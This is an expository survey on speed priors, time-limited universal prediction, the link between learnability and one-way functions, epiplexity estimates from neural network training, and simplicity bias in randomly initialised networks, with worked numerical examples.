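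These figures are for sequences in which every bit is predictable. In 00 11 00 00 11…, only every second bit is predictable, because it repeats the bit before it. If coin flips supply the other bits, the whole sequence comes from a fast random source, and the theorem for S_Kt applies. Bauwens and Kuznetsov study M in the harder case where the other bits can be arbitrary. M's error on the repeated bits still tends to zero. But for some computable patterns, its errors on the predictable bits have an infinite sum, although the sum of their squares is finite.

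### Why the guarantee for S_Fast is weaker

In the deterministic example, S_Fast does nearly as well. It counts the program's 100 bits twice, so its total log loss is at most about 240 bits instead of 140. Filan and colleagues prove that on any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time, the number of errors S_Fast makes grows only like log n.

Random data are different because the programs that print them must contain the random part. For example, if a source prints a 1 with probability 0.9, independently each time, the informed predictor loses about 469,000 bits over a million symbols, and the decoder needs about as many input bits. S_Kt penalizes these bits once, and the penalty cancels against the informed predictor's loss. S_Fast penalizes them twice, so the same proof gives a regret bound of about 469,000 bits. This bound grows in proportion to n, so it doesn't usefully limit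 the number of errors.

Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast fails on random data but leave the question open, and no later paper appears to have settled it. A short calculation supports their suspicion. S_Fast weights programs by 2^(−2|p|) and divides by running time, so S_Fast(x) is at most a constant times M(x)². Its total log loss on random data is therefore about twice M's.

Part of this extra loss is harmless because it comes from probability that S_Fast assigns to neither next bit, which rescaling the predictions to sum to one restores. For a fair coin, squaring the probabilities gives a quarter each, which rescales to one half each. For the source with 90% ones, squaring gives 0.81 and 0.01, which rescales to about 98.8% and 1.2%. A predictor with these probabilities would still guess the more common bit, but it would be badly overconfident, which matters when missing a rare bit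 has serious consequences. Nobody has proved that S_Fast's individual predictions follow this pattern.

### What the priors cost to compute

A computer can calculate S_Fast(x) to within 1% by stopping after phase k once 2^(−k), the most that later phases can add, is less than 1% of the total so far. Every n-bit string has a program that copies it out, and this program adds about 2^(−2n) divided by a polynomial in n to the total. About 2n phases are therefore enough. Ignoring polynomial factors, they take 2^(2n) steps, which is about 10^12 for 20 bits and 10^30 for 50 bits.

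The method of Filan and colleagues for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, because long programs can hold much more of the weight than in S_Fast. A program longer than k bits needs more than k steps just to read its own code, so S_Kt divides its weight by more than k, but the undivided weights of all such programs might add up to nearly one. After phase k, the method therefore guarantees only that the missing part is at most about 2/k. For a string x of n bits, it may need about 2^n phases to make this small compared with S_Kt(x), and these take about 2^(2^n) steps. For 20 bits, the number of steps has more than 300,000 digits. S_Fast penalizes length twice, which weakens its guarantee on random data but also makes it much faster to compute.

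Both priors take less time to compute on data that a fast program can print. If a program p prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps, it contributes at least 2^(−2|p|)/f(n) to S_Fast, so the computation can stop much earlier. Prediction also requires the probability of the continuation that p does not print. A slightly longer program can run p for n symbols and then print the other bit, which gives that probability a similar lower bound. When f is a polynomial, computing S_Fast's prediction takes polynomial time, while computing S_Kt's takes exponential time.

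The computation time grows polynomially with n, but the constant in front of the polynomial contains a factor of 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. In the example above, S_Fast would need at least 10^72 steps to handle a million symbols, while the program prints them in 10^12 steps.

No method can compute either prior in polynomial time on all strings, even approximately. Filan and colleagues prove this for S_Kt with a time-limited version of Putnam's argument. If a polynomial-time program could compute S_Kt to within some fixed percentage, Putnam's construction would produce a sequence on which the program mispredicts every bit. That sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, because each new bit requires only two runs of the program. The loss bound would then apply and allow only about log n errors in the first n bits, contradicting the construction. The bound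 also covers the approximation, because a fixed percentage error in the prior adds only a constant to the log loss.

A similar argument works for S_Fast, because any predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence must take more than polynomial time on some data. This is compatible with S_Fast taking only polynomial time on each easy sequence, since the polynomial depends on the sequence and no single polynomial covers them all.

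### Learning within a fixed budget

A user who cannot run that much computation has to set a time limit beforehand, and can then at best match every other method that keeps to the same limit. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, describes a method that eventually does this for classification tasks, such as labelling images. It learns from n independent labelled examples and is compared with other learning algorithms, which take examples and return a classifier.

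The method adapts Levin search. It takes the first log n Turing machines in a fixed ordering and runs each on 99% of the examples for at most T(n) steps. It then tests the resulting classifiers on the remaining 1% and returns the one with the fewest errors. The procedure takes about T(n) steps, multiplied by a factor that grows like a power of log n.

On average, the chosen classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best of these machines, trained on 99% of the data, by at most

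$$10\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln n+\ln 2}{n}}$$

With a million examples, the excess is about 2.6 percentage points. It is small because the test set is used to rank only a few candidates. If the best algorithm's error falls like n^(−α), with α below one half, the error of Nakkiran's method eventually falls at the same rate. An algorithm that improves faster can stay ahead, because noise in the test scores then limits Nakkiran's method.

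Such a method does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Nakkiran explains that the theorems fix the number of examples first and then find a distribution on which the learner does badly. Here the distribution and the rival are chosen first, and the number of examples then grows until the method catches up. The rival must also be a program, whereas the theorems allow any function.

The method's weakness is that it needs too many examples, because it first tries machine number k when the number of examples, n, reaches about e^k. With a million examples it tries only the first 13 machines, and to reach machine number 1,000 it would need about 10^434 examples. In principle the list contains every current neural network with its exact trained weights, and every non-quantum learning method that anyone will ever discover, but those machines are astronomically far down the list. Nakkiran calls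 the method impractical and presents it partly as a warning about results that hold only "for large enough n".

A variant needs no preset time limit, and the user can stop it at any time. It runs the machines in parallel and keeps the best classifier found so far. After T steps, each of the log n machines has run for T/log n steps, so the result is about as good as if the user had set that limit in advance.

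*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) builds a similar search into a neural network. The network applies one small set of weights at every position and in every layer, so a constant number of weights can encode any short learning algorithm. For any such algorithm, random initialisation has a constant chance of producing weights that perform at least as well. With enough restarts and a validation set to choose among the results, the network matches every efficient learning algorithm of a given constant size in polynomial time. Again, the constants are too large for practical use. We also learn little about gradient descent from this result, because random initialisation finds the algorithm and gradient descent only stores the training examples in other weights.

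### When the search finds only a nearly shortest description

A search that stops early returns the best description it has found, which may not be the shortest. The effect of this on prediction is easiest to study for the minimum description length principle, which replaces the mixture with a single model. After data x, it chooses the model ν that minimises

$$\beta\,K(\nu)-\log_2\nu(x)$$

and uses that model alone to predict the next bit. K(ν) is the length of the model's shortest description, and the other term is the number of bits needed to state the data given the model. In the standard version, β is 1. A larger β penalises complicated models more heavily.

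Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, ask what happens if the learner may choose any model whose score is close to the minimum. They add up the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over an infinite sequence. If the learner always comes within C bits of the minimum, and β is at least 1, this total is at most

$$336\,\beta\,2^{C/\beta}\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

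where μ is the true source. The total is finite, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. But the bound is enormous compared with M's, which grows in proportion to K(μ). For a source with a 10-bit description, M's bound is about 7, while this one is about 344,000 even when C is 0. Each extra bit of C doubles it when β is 1.

Much of this gap is real. Suppose that the true source prints only zeros and has a prior weight of 1/1,024, and that there are 1,023 false models with the same weight. Each false model agrees with the true source except at one step, where it assigns probability 1/2 to a 1. This step is different for each model. Until then, a false model fits the data as well as the true one, so a learner that picks a single model can choose it at the step where it is wrong. If this happens every time, the learner uses every false model once, and its total squared error is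 about 511. A mixture would be barely affected, because at each step it gives only a small share of the weight to the one model that is wrong.

If β is below 1, the guarantee fails completely. Suppose β is one half and the data are 1,000 fair coin flips. The fair-coin model needs about 1,000 bits to state the data. A model that contains the flips needs no further bits for the data, and its own 1,000 bits count for only 500. This model predicts the next flip with certainty. Li and colleagues show that a learner can choose such a model after every flip and still stay within a fixed number of bits of the best score, so its predictions never improve.

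A percentage tolerance fails for every value of β, because it allows more bits as the data grow. After a million fair coin flips, the best score is about a million bits, and a tolerance of 1% allows 10,000 more. A model that gives heads a probability of 55% needs only about 7,300 extra bits, so the learner may keep using it forever. All these results concern the worst choice the rule permits, and they do not show that a particular search method would make it.

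No program can also guarantee a fixed tolerance over all computable models. If a program could always find a model within C bits of the minimum, with β at least 1, its predictions would converge for every computable source, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible. The positive result can therefore help in practice only with restricted classes of models, where a search can bound its distance from the minimum.

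### Approximating the mixture itself

A learner can instead approximate the whole mixture, and the bound on its extra log loss then depends on how the approximation is measured. An approximation within 1% of a prior on every string adds at most 0.015 bits to the total log loss on any data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a weaker condition, that the extra log loss is at most η bits on average over data drawn from the mixture.

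The exact mixture has a total squared error of order log(1/w) on a source with weight w. The approximation can add an error of order η/w, and Li and Teng prove that for the universal mixture this worst case occurs for infinitely many sources. If w is 2^(−30) and η is 0.001 bits, η/w is about a million.

The errors can be this large because the average gives little weight to rare data. For example, a source might always print the same sequence, and the mixture might give some opening part of that sequence a probability of 2^(−30). The approximation could match the mixture's predictions everywhere except after this opening, where it assigns probability one half to each of the next million bits. Data drawn from the mixture start with this opening only about once in a billion times, so the average extra loss is at most 0.001 bits. But the source always prints this opening, so the approximation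 predicts the next million bits of its sequence no better than chance.

Averaged over sources according to their weights, the extra squared error is of order η. Li and Teng also cover cases between these extremes, in which the learner meets sources in different proportions from those in the mixture. If no source becomes more than r times as common, the average error is at most of order log r + rη. With η at 0.001, the second term adds about 1 to this bound when r is 1,000 and about a million when r is a billion.

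## What a predictor with limited time can learn

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. A learner also needs time to find a good program, and most of the huge numbers in the previous section measure the time this search takes, because the methods there try every program up to some length. A cleverer method might search much faster on some kinds of data, but cryptography gives good reason to think that no method searches quickly on all data that short, fast programs can produce.

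### A short, fast program that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose a generator with 1,000 bits of code turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits in 2^30 steps, or about a second. The output's Levin complexity is then at most about 1,158 bits, the sum of the code length, the seed length and the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. By the mixture argument, a predictor based on S_Kt makes at most about 1,158 wrong guesses on these million bits, while random guessing makes about 500,000.

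Nobody can carry out this prediction in practice. Levin search needs about 2^1158 steps to find the program. Even a learner who already knows the generator's code has to find the seed, and a computer that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years to go through all 2^128. A total log loss of 1,158 bits is tiny over a million bits, but the search is infeasible because its running time grows exponentially with that number.

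Trying every seed is only the most obvious method, so the definition of a generator has to rule out all efficient ones. Let G be the generator, s a random seed of k bits, and u a truly random string as long as the output. For every test D that runs in polynomial time, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\right|$$

must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², or one over any other polynomial in k. Levin, in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, explains that the output cannot be random in Kolmogorov's sense, but that checking this takes an unrealistic amount of time.

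A good predictor would provide such a test. A predictor that guessed 51% of the generator's bits correctly would get about 510,000 right out of a million. On truly random bits it would get 500,000, give or take about 500, so counting its correct guesses would distinguish the generator's output from random bits. Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982, showing that if no efficient predictor does better than chance, the output passes every other efficient test too.

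These statements hold on average over seeds. A predictor with the right seed built in would predict one string perfectly and fail on almost all the others. The definition also concerns seeds of growing length, so for a fixed length such as 128 bits, users rely on nobody having broken the particular design. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

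Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, because each can be built from the other. A one-way function is one that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot efficiently invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently invert every quickly computable function. Most cryptographers nevertheless believe that one-way functions exist, and much of modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

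### Why prediction and cryptography exclude each other

If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict every fast source. According to *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), this holds even if the learner can make any polynomial number of observations and is allowed a constant error. The paper proves a similar limit for quantum computers that try to predict quantum data, assuming that one-way puzzles exist. These puzzles are a quantum relative of one-way functions. A computer can easily produce a puzzle together with its solution but cannot solve a puzzle it receives.

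*No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) also states the converse: "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". Universal extrapolation here means estimating the probability of the next value of almost any unknown sequence that a program generates within a known polynomial time. The average time this takes is polynomially related to the average time needed to invert the hardest one-way function.

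To see how breaking cryptography would help with prediction, consider a function f that treats a random string r as a program, runs it on a universal machine for t steps, and returns the first n bits of its output. This function is quick to compute. If no one-way functions exist, a learner can predict as follows.

1. Take the n bits of data x and look for a string r with f(r) = x. An efficient inverter finds one for typical x.
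2. Make the inverter choose r almost uniformly from all the strings that work. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 how to do this whenever ordinary inversion is possible.
3. Look at what the program r prints after x, and use that as a sample of what comes next.

In effect, the learner samples programs that print the data within t steps, in proportion to their weight in M. By repeating the procedure, it estimates the probability of each next bit. The inverter searches for the programs, so the learner never has to list them.

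This equivalence concerns time, not memory. Impagliazzo and Levin describe a version of M restricted to programs that use at most memory S. Whether or not one-way functions exist, a randomised computer can evaluate this version with only a constant factor more memory than S, but it may need about 2^S steps.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, note that the 1990 paper gives no details of its algorithm, and supply a full theory. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which some problems are hard on typical inputs, yet no one-way functions exist. People there would have neither fast algorithms for these problems nor secure cryptography, but Hirahara and Nanashima show that machine learning would work very well.

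In their setting, an efficient random process picks a hidden state of s bits. A fast program then produces one observation after another and may change the state each time. The learner sees only the observations and doesn't know either program. It must approximate the distribution of the next observation to within ε, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than ε, and it may fail with probability δ. An efficient learner for all such sources exists if and only if there are no one-way functions. (Strictly, the theorem also excludes functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths but easy at others.)

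Such a learner needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations. For a 128-bit state, with ε and δ both at 0.1, this is about 128,000, ignoring constant factors. An earlier method by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum needed on the order of s/(ε⁴δ²), or 128 million, and it also required knowledge of the programs that the source used.

If one-way functions exist, no learner with limited time can predict every fast source even slightly better than chance. Hirahara and Nanashima's list of equivalent tasks includes predicting a hidden function's values with this low accuracy, even when the learner can query the function at inputs of its choice.

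The positive result covers typical states. It can fail for a state that no efficient process is likely to pick, because the running time grows exponentially with the computational depth of the data,

$$cd^t(x)=-\log_2 Q^t(x)-K(x)$$

where Q^t(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints x within t steps when it runs on random bits. Depth is roughly the number of extra bits a description needs because of the time limit. A fast random process rarely produces deep strings. The probability of a depth above k is at most about t·2^(−k), so with t at 2^30, a depth above 50 has a probability of about one in a million, again up to a constant factor.

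### Predicting and measuring complexity

A learner that could measure how far data can be compressed might use the measurements to predict. The relevant measure is time-limited Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a fixed number of steps (Kt sets no such limit). Meta-complexity is the study of how hard such measures are to compute.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when time-limited complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly" means that every efficient algorithm gets at least a small share of strings wrong, and this share shrinks no faster than polynomially with string length. One half of the proof uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, and returns ℓ and the program's output. To compute the complexity of a string z, an algorithm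 tries to invert this function on (1, z), (2, z) and so on. The first ℓ for which it succeeds is the length of the shortest program that outputs z within the time limit. An algorithm that can invert functions that are fast to compute can therefore find the complexity of most strings.

In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove a stronger guarantee under a stronger assumption. If an efficient algorithm could estimate time-limited complexity on every string, including atypical ones, then an efficient learner could predict every source with a short, fast program, even if an adversary chose the program. The assumption holds if all problems in NP are easy on typical inputs.

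Hirahara and Nanashima's algorithm has to cope with deep data, since an adversary may choose a program that no efficient process would find. It therefore divides the past observations into advice and context. The advice consists of all completed blocks, which candidate programs can read as auxiliary input. The context is the unfinished block, which a candidate must reproduce before its continuation counts as a prediction. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains why this helps. Under the same assumption, the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to little more than the depth of the whole sequence. The average depth over many blocks is therefore small, and the learner can predict most of them quickly.

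The table gives the guarantee under each assumption. Each source has a description of s bits, each observation has n bits, and the counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | What the learner can predict | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | No efficient learner predicts all fast sources | Any polynomial number is too few |
| No one-way functions exist | An efficient learner predicts fast sources whose hidden state comes from an efficient random process | s/(ε²δ) |
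| An efficient algorithm estimates time-limited complexity on every string | An efficient learner predicts every fast source | n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) |
| The learner has unlimited time | M predicts every computable source | s/(ε²δ) |

If observations are one bit, s = 128, and ε = δ = 0.1, the count is about 13 trillion in the third row and 128,000 in the second and fourth rows. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

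Most cryptographers think the second and third rows don't describe our world. The first row concerns learners that must succeed on every fast source, so it doesn't mean that learning is hopeless. As Goldberg and colleagues point out, the learning algorithms people use have no such guarantee, and nobody knows how to break standard cryptography with them. Neural networks can do well on text and images while failing completely on encrypted files.

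Another theorem in their survey applies to one source at a time and makes no assumption about one-way functions. It concerns data split into short blocks, and the shortest fast description of each block given all the earlier blocks. An efficient learner can predict the source to a fixed accuracy if and only if the average total length of these descriptions is not much more than the source's entropy, the shortest average code length possible with unlimited time. The learner's running time grows quickly as the required accuracy increases, and it is not known whether a better method exists.

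The generator with a 128-bit seed fails this condition. The million-bit string as a whole is highly compressible, because a single description of it needs to include the seed only once. But a predictor has to work through the string piece by piece. If the string is divided into 25,000 blocks of 40 bits, a fast program can't recover the seed from the earlier blocks, so to print the next one it needs either the 128-bit seed or the 40 bits of the block itself. The block is shorter than the seed, so the descriptions add up to about a million bits, the length of the original string.

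### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues take the learner's time limit as given, and ask how much of the data then looks like structure and how much like noise. They consider a random source X of n-bit strings and all programs P that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability they give to any string, and draw a random string with those probabilities. Among these programs they choose the one that minimises

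$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit, averaged over the data the source might produce. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of X, written S_T(X), which counts the bits of structure a model needs to store. The program's expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), which counts the bits that remain unpredictable.

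For a million fair coin flips, the best program gives every string the same probability, so epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. For a source that prints either 0101… or 1010…, both quantities are small. A source has high epiplexity only if a longer program improves prediction enough to save more bits than its extra length adds.

For a pseudorandom generator G with a random k-bit seed and n bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that

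$$n-2-n\varepsilon<H_{\text{Poly}}(G)\le n+c\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G)\le c+n\varepsilon$$

Here "Poly" stands for any polynomial time limit, c is a constant, and ε is the largest advantage an efficient test has in telling the output from random bits. If ε is a billionth and n is a million, the time-bounded entropy is at least 999,997 bits. With unlimited time, the entropy is only that of the seed, 128 bits.

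On a truly random string, any code has at most a 2^(−j) chance of saving at least j bits. A fast model that regularly saved many bits on the generator's output would therefore be an efficient test, which the definition of a generator rules out. The second bound follows from the first. The simple program for coin flips has a total description length of n + c, so the best program's total is no greater, and nearly all of it is entropy.

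This theorem depends on the seed being random. If X is always the same million-bit string, P can contain the seed. With 1,000 bits of generator code, epiplexity is then at most about 1,128 bits and the entropy can be close to zero. But finding the seed from the string alone is as hard as before. The time limit T applies to running P, not to finding it, so epiplexity, like Kt, leaves out the computation needed for the search. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could instead allow only models that a given training procedure can reach, which would account for that computation.

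The proven lower bound on how much structure can exist is also weak. If one-way functions exist, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least like the logarithm of n, the number of bits of data. For a million bits, that logarithm is about 20. The proof is a counting argument and doesn't identify any such source. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is very modest, far below what they see with some natural data. Claims that text or games contain millions of bits of structure therefore rest on measurements.

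For a predictor with limited time, a deterministic program can also create information. The generator turns 128 bits of time-bounded entropy into about a million, although neither Shannon entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity can grow much when a short program processes data. The order of the data matters too. A fast predictor can easily predict the product of two large primes if the file lists the primes first, but if the product comes first, it has to treat the primes as nearly random.

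### Measuring epiplexity with neural networks

Nobody can search through all programs that run within T steps, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They use two ways to describe a network, both based on its training process rather than its final weights. Storing every weight would greatly overstate how much a large network has learned, since many weights have barely changed from their random starting values.

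Prequential coding uses the ordinary loss curve. The network predicts each training example before it learns from it, and its log loss at that moment is the number of bits needed to send the example to a receiver who trains an identical copy. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. To estimate the network's share, one subtracts the loss that the final network would have had on the same examples:

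$$|P_{\text{preq}}|\approx\sum_i\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right)$$

where P_i is the network just before it sees example Z_i. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 to 3 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) over ten million tokens and then stays flat, the estimate is 25 million bits, or about three megabytes. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

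The estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound on the difference. The subtraction also relies on symmetry of information, the rule that describing two objects together takes as many bits as describing one and then the other given the first. The rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity up to a small error, but can fail under a time limit, as the primes and their product suggest.

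Requential coding avoids both problems. A "student" network learns from examples that a "teacher" network makes up. The receiver has a copy of the student but not of the teacher. The receiver doesn't need any particular example, only some typical sample of what the teacher produces, so the cost depends on how far the two networks disagree. If KL is the expected number of extra bits for coding the teacher's output with the student's probabilities, a sample costs on average at most about

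$$KL+\log_2(1+KL)+4$$

bits. For a KL of 1,000 bits, this is about 1,014. By replaying the training, the receiver rebuilds the student exactly, in a known amount of time. Adding up the costs gives a true code length for the student network. The method is typically two to ten times slower than prequential coding. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

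With either method, Finzi and colleagues vary the network's size and the amount of training data, and keep the combination with the lowest total description length for a given amount of computation. The resulting network's code length estimates the epiplexity, and its loss on the data estimates the time-bounded entropy.

One experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify the rule. For each rule, networks were trained on 100 million tokens to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, the loss quickly reached its minimum, so the estimated epiplexity and entropy were both low. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Under rule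 30, which looks chaotic, the networks made no progress, so the estimated entropy was as high as possible and the estimated epiplexity was about zero.

A speed prior would give the three rules almost the same weight, since their programs differ in only eight bits and take about the same time to run. For the networks, the rules differed greatly in difficulty. This fits the distinction between running a program and finding it, but the result for rule 30 shows that the estimates can be misleading.

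Finzi and colleagues say the network fails on rule 30 because limited computation cannot predict the rule's output. But the network sees the starting row, and a short program can simulate the rule from there in 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which takes far less computation than a large network uses. By the formal definition, with the network's own time budget, the output given the starting row therefore has almost no time-bounded entropy and only a little structure. Yet the estimate assigns nearly a full bit of entropy to every cell. The experiment doesn't show whether the network is unable to carry out 48 sequential steps or training failed to find weights that do so. Gradient descent can also fail to learn parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, even though a short, fast program can compute it.

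A trained network gives an upper bound on the total description length of the data, at least with requential coding. It doesn't give reliable bounds on structure and noise separately, because a better program outside the class of networks might describe apparent noise with a few bits of structure.

A second experiment with rule 30 used only eight steps. When the network had to predict the starting row and then the result, it reached the lowest possible loss. Finzi and colleagues also wrote a program by hand for this forward calculation, in a language designed to match what such networks can compute. When the result came first, the loss stayed above the minimum for every row length they tried. Both orders contain the same information in principle, and this difference would be expected if rule 30 is hard to invert. It could also come from the architecture or the training, since nobody has proved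 that rule 30 is one-way.

Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on chess games from the website Lichess, giving either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. The position can be worked out from the moves by playing them through, but recovering the moves from the position requires guessing. With enough computation, the second order gave both a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity, so the network predicted worse but seemed to learn more. With small compute budgets, the difference disappeared. They suggest that the harder order forces the network to build a richer representation of the board. The loss curves fit this explanation, but they measure only how many bits the network absorbed, not what those bits represent.

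## How much of a network's parameter space each function occupies

To study why a network learns one function instead of another that fits the data equally well, researchers can look at untrained networks. They set the weights at random many times and count which functions come up most often.

Even if all settings of a network's weights are equally likely, some functions can come up far more often than others. The same happens when coin flips choose a program, which is why M favours short programs. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* suggests that neural networks may work roughly the same way, with weight settings in place of programs.

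### The prior over functions

Let p(w) be the probability density of the random weights w. The prior probability of a function f is the chance that a network with random weights computes it:

$$P(f)=\int \mathbf{1}[\text{the network with weights } w \text{ computes } f]\;p(w)\,dw$$

The term in bold is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the share of parameter space that f occupies, weighted by p. The main theoretical claim about this prior is an upper bound,

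$$P(f)\;\lesssim\;2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where a and b depend on the parameter-function map but not on f.

The bound comes from data compression. If a program of c bits can calculate P(f) for every f, one can give each function a code word of about −log₂ P(f) bits. The program and the code word together describe f, so K(f) is at most about c − log₂ P(f). This means P(f) is at most about 2^(−K(f)+c), so a function that takes many bits to describe cannot be common. K cannot be computed, so researchers substitute an estimate, and the constants a and b allow for the difference.

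This argument is useful only if c is small compared with K(f). That is plausible for a network that classifies large collections of images, because a short program can describe the architecture. But a function with only 128 possible inputs and yes-or-no outputs can be written out in 128 bits, which is probably less than the length of a program that calculates P. If so, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

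The bound is also only an upper bound. M gives every string with a short program a high probability, because a universal machine can run any program, but a network may have very few parameter settings that compute a given simple function. The bound would hold even for a network that computed all functions equally often.

Parity is probably a simple but rare function. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies a simplified network that corresponds to logical formulas in which ORs join groups of ANDs. The network's prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas of this kind. A two-line program computes the parity of seven bits, but the shortest such formula has 64 groups of seven terms each. Random weights in this network should therefore almost never produce parity.

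P(f) includes no penalty for running time within the fixed limit set by the network's architecture. A ten-layer network, for example, takes the same number of steps for every function it computes, and functions that need more steps have zero probability.

### Random networks with seven inputs

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured this prior for functions that take seven bits and return one. Such functions have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, of them. They represented each function as a 128-bit string by listing its outputs in a fixed order. In place of K, they used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts the new patterns that appear as a string is read from start to end. Random-looking strings get higher scores than repetitive ones.

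They found that when they chose the weights of a ReLU network at random, the maximum probability of getting a given function fell exponentially with the function's complexity. The result hardly depended on how they chose the random weights. They argued that if real data are also simple, this bias helps explain why networks generalise.

Lempel-Ziv complexity also ignores running time, but it misses many patterns that a program could exploit. For example, it assigns high complexity to the output of a pseudorandom generator, although a short program can print that output. The measure detects mainly repetition, which is quick to compute, so these experiments cannot distinguish a preference for short programs from a preference for short and fast ones. Critics also doubt that such a crude measure provides any evidence about M.

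Another weakness of the 2018 work was that the simplicity bias of its networks could not be changed very much, so some other property might have caused the good generalisation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by replacing the ReLU with the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The behaviour of deep tanh networks depends strongly on the spread of their initial weights. With a standard deviation of 1, the networks are in or near an "ordered" regime, where similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. With a standard deviation of 8, they are in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

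Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random parameter settings for networks with ten layers of 40 units. They estimated that even in the chaotic network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This network still almost always produced complex functions, because there are so many more of them.

About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and the total probability is about the same at each complexity. The ordered network's behavior was close to this. If the bias is slightly weaker, and the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as those of complexity 50.

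Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set, and one picked uniformly at random would on average do no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the ordered network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. It usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually learned more complex ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

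Another experiment discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. The even-handed learner's error grew in proportion to the limit. The ordered network's error hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity, because the network rarely found functions more complex than the target.

The pattern was similar for images. The networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs, and their test error increased as larger initial weights and more layers made them more chaotic. The complexity measure was the density of boundaries between the network's answers, which has no direct connection to program length or running time. This evidence is also weaker than that from the seven-bit experiments, because there were too many possible functions for Mingard and colleagues to calculate how prior and data combine.

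Mingard's thesis adds that the priors of many networks follow Zipf's law, where the k-th most likely function has probability proportional to 1/k. A prior proportional to 2^(−K) has this property, because about 2^K functions are at least as simple as one of complexity K. The universal prior also follows the law in the limit. But two networks could both follow Zipf's law while giving the highest probabilities to quite different functions.

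### Does gradient descent choose the same functions?

An ideal Bayesian learner starts with the prior P(f) and rules out every function that makes an error on the training set S. The functions that remain keep their relative probabilities:

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}\quad\text{if } f \text{ fits } S,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S. Dividing the prior probability of each of these functions by P(S) gives the posterior distribution. One could sample from the posterior by drawing random weights until the network made no errors on S. Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the weights and adjusts it to reduce the error, so it is not guaranteed to find each function as often as random sampling does.

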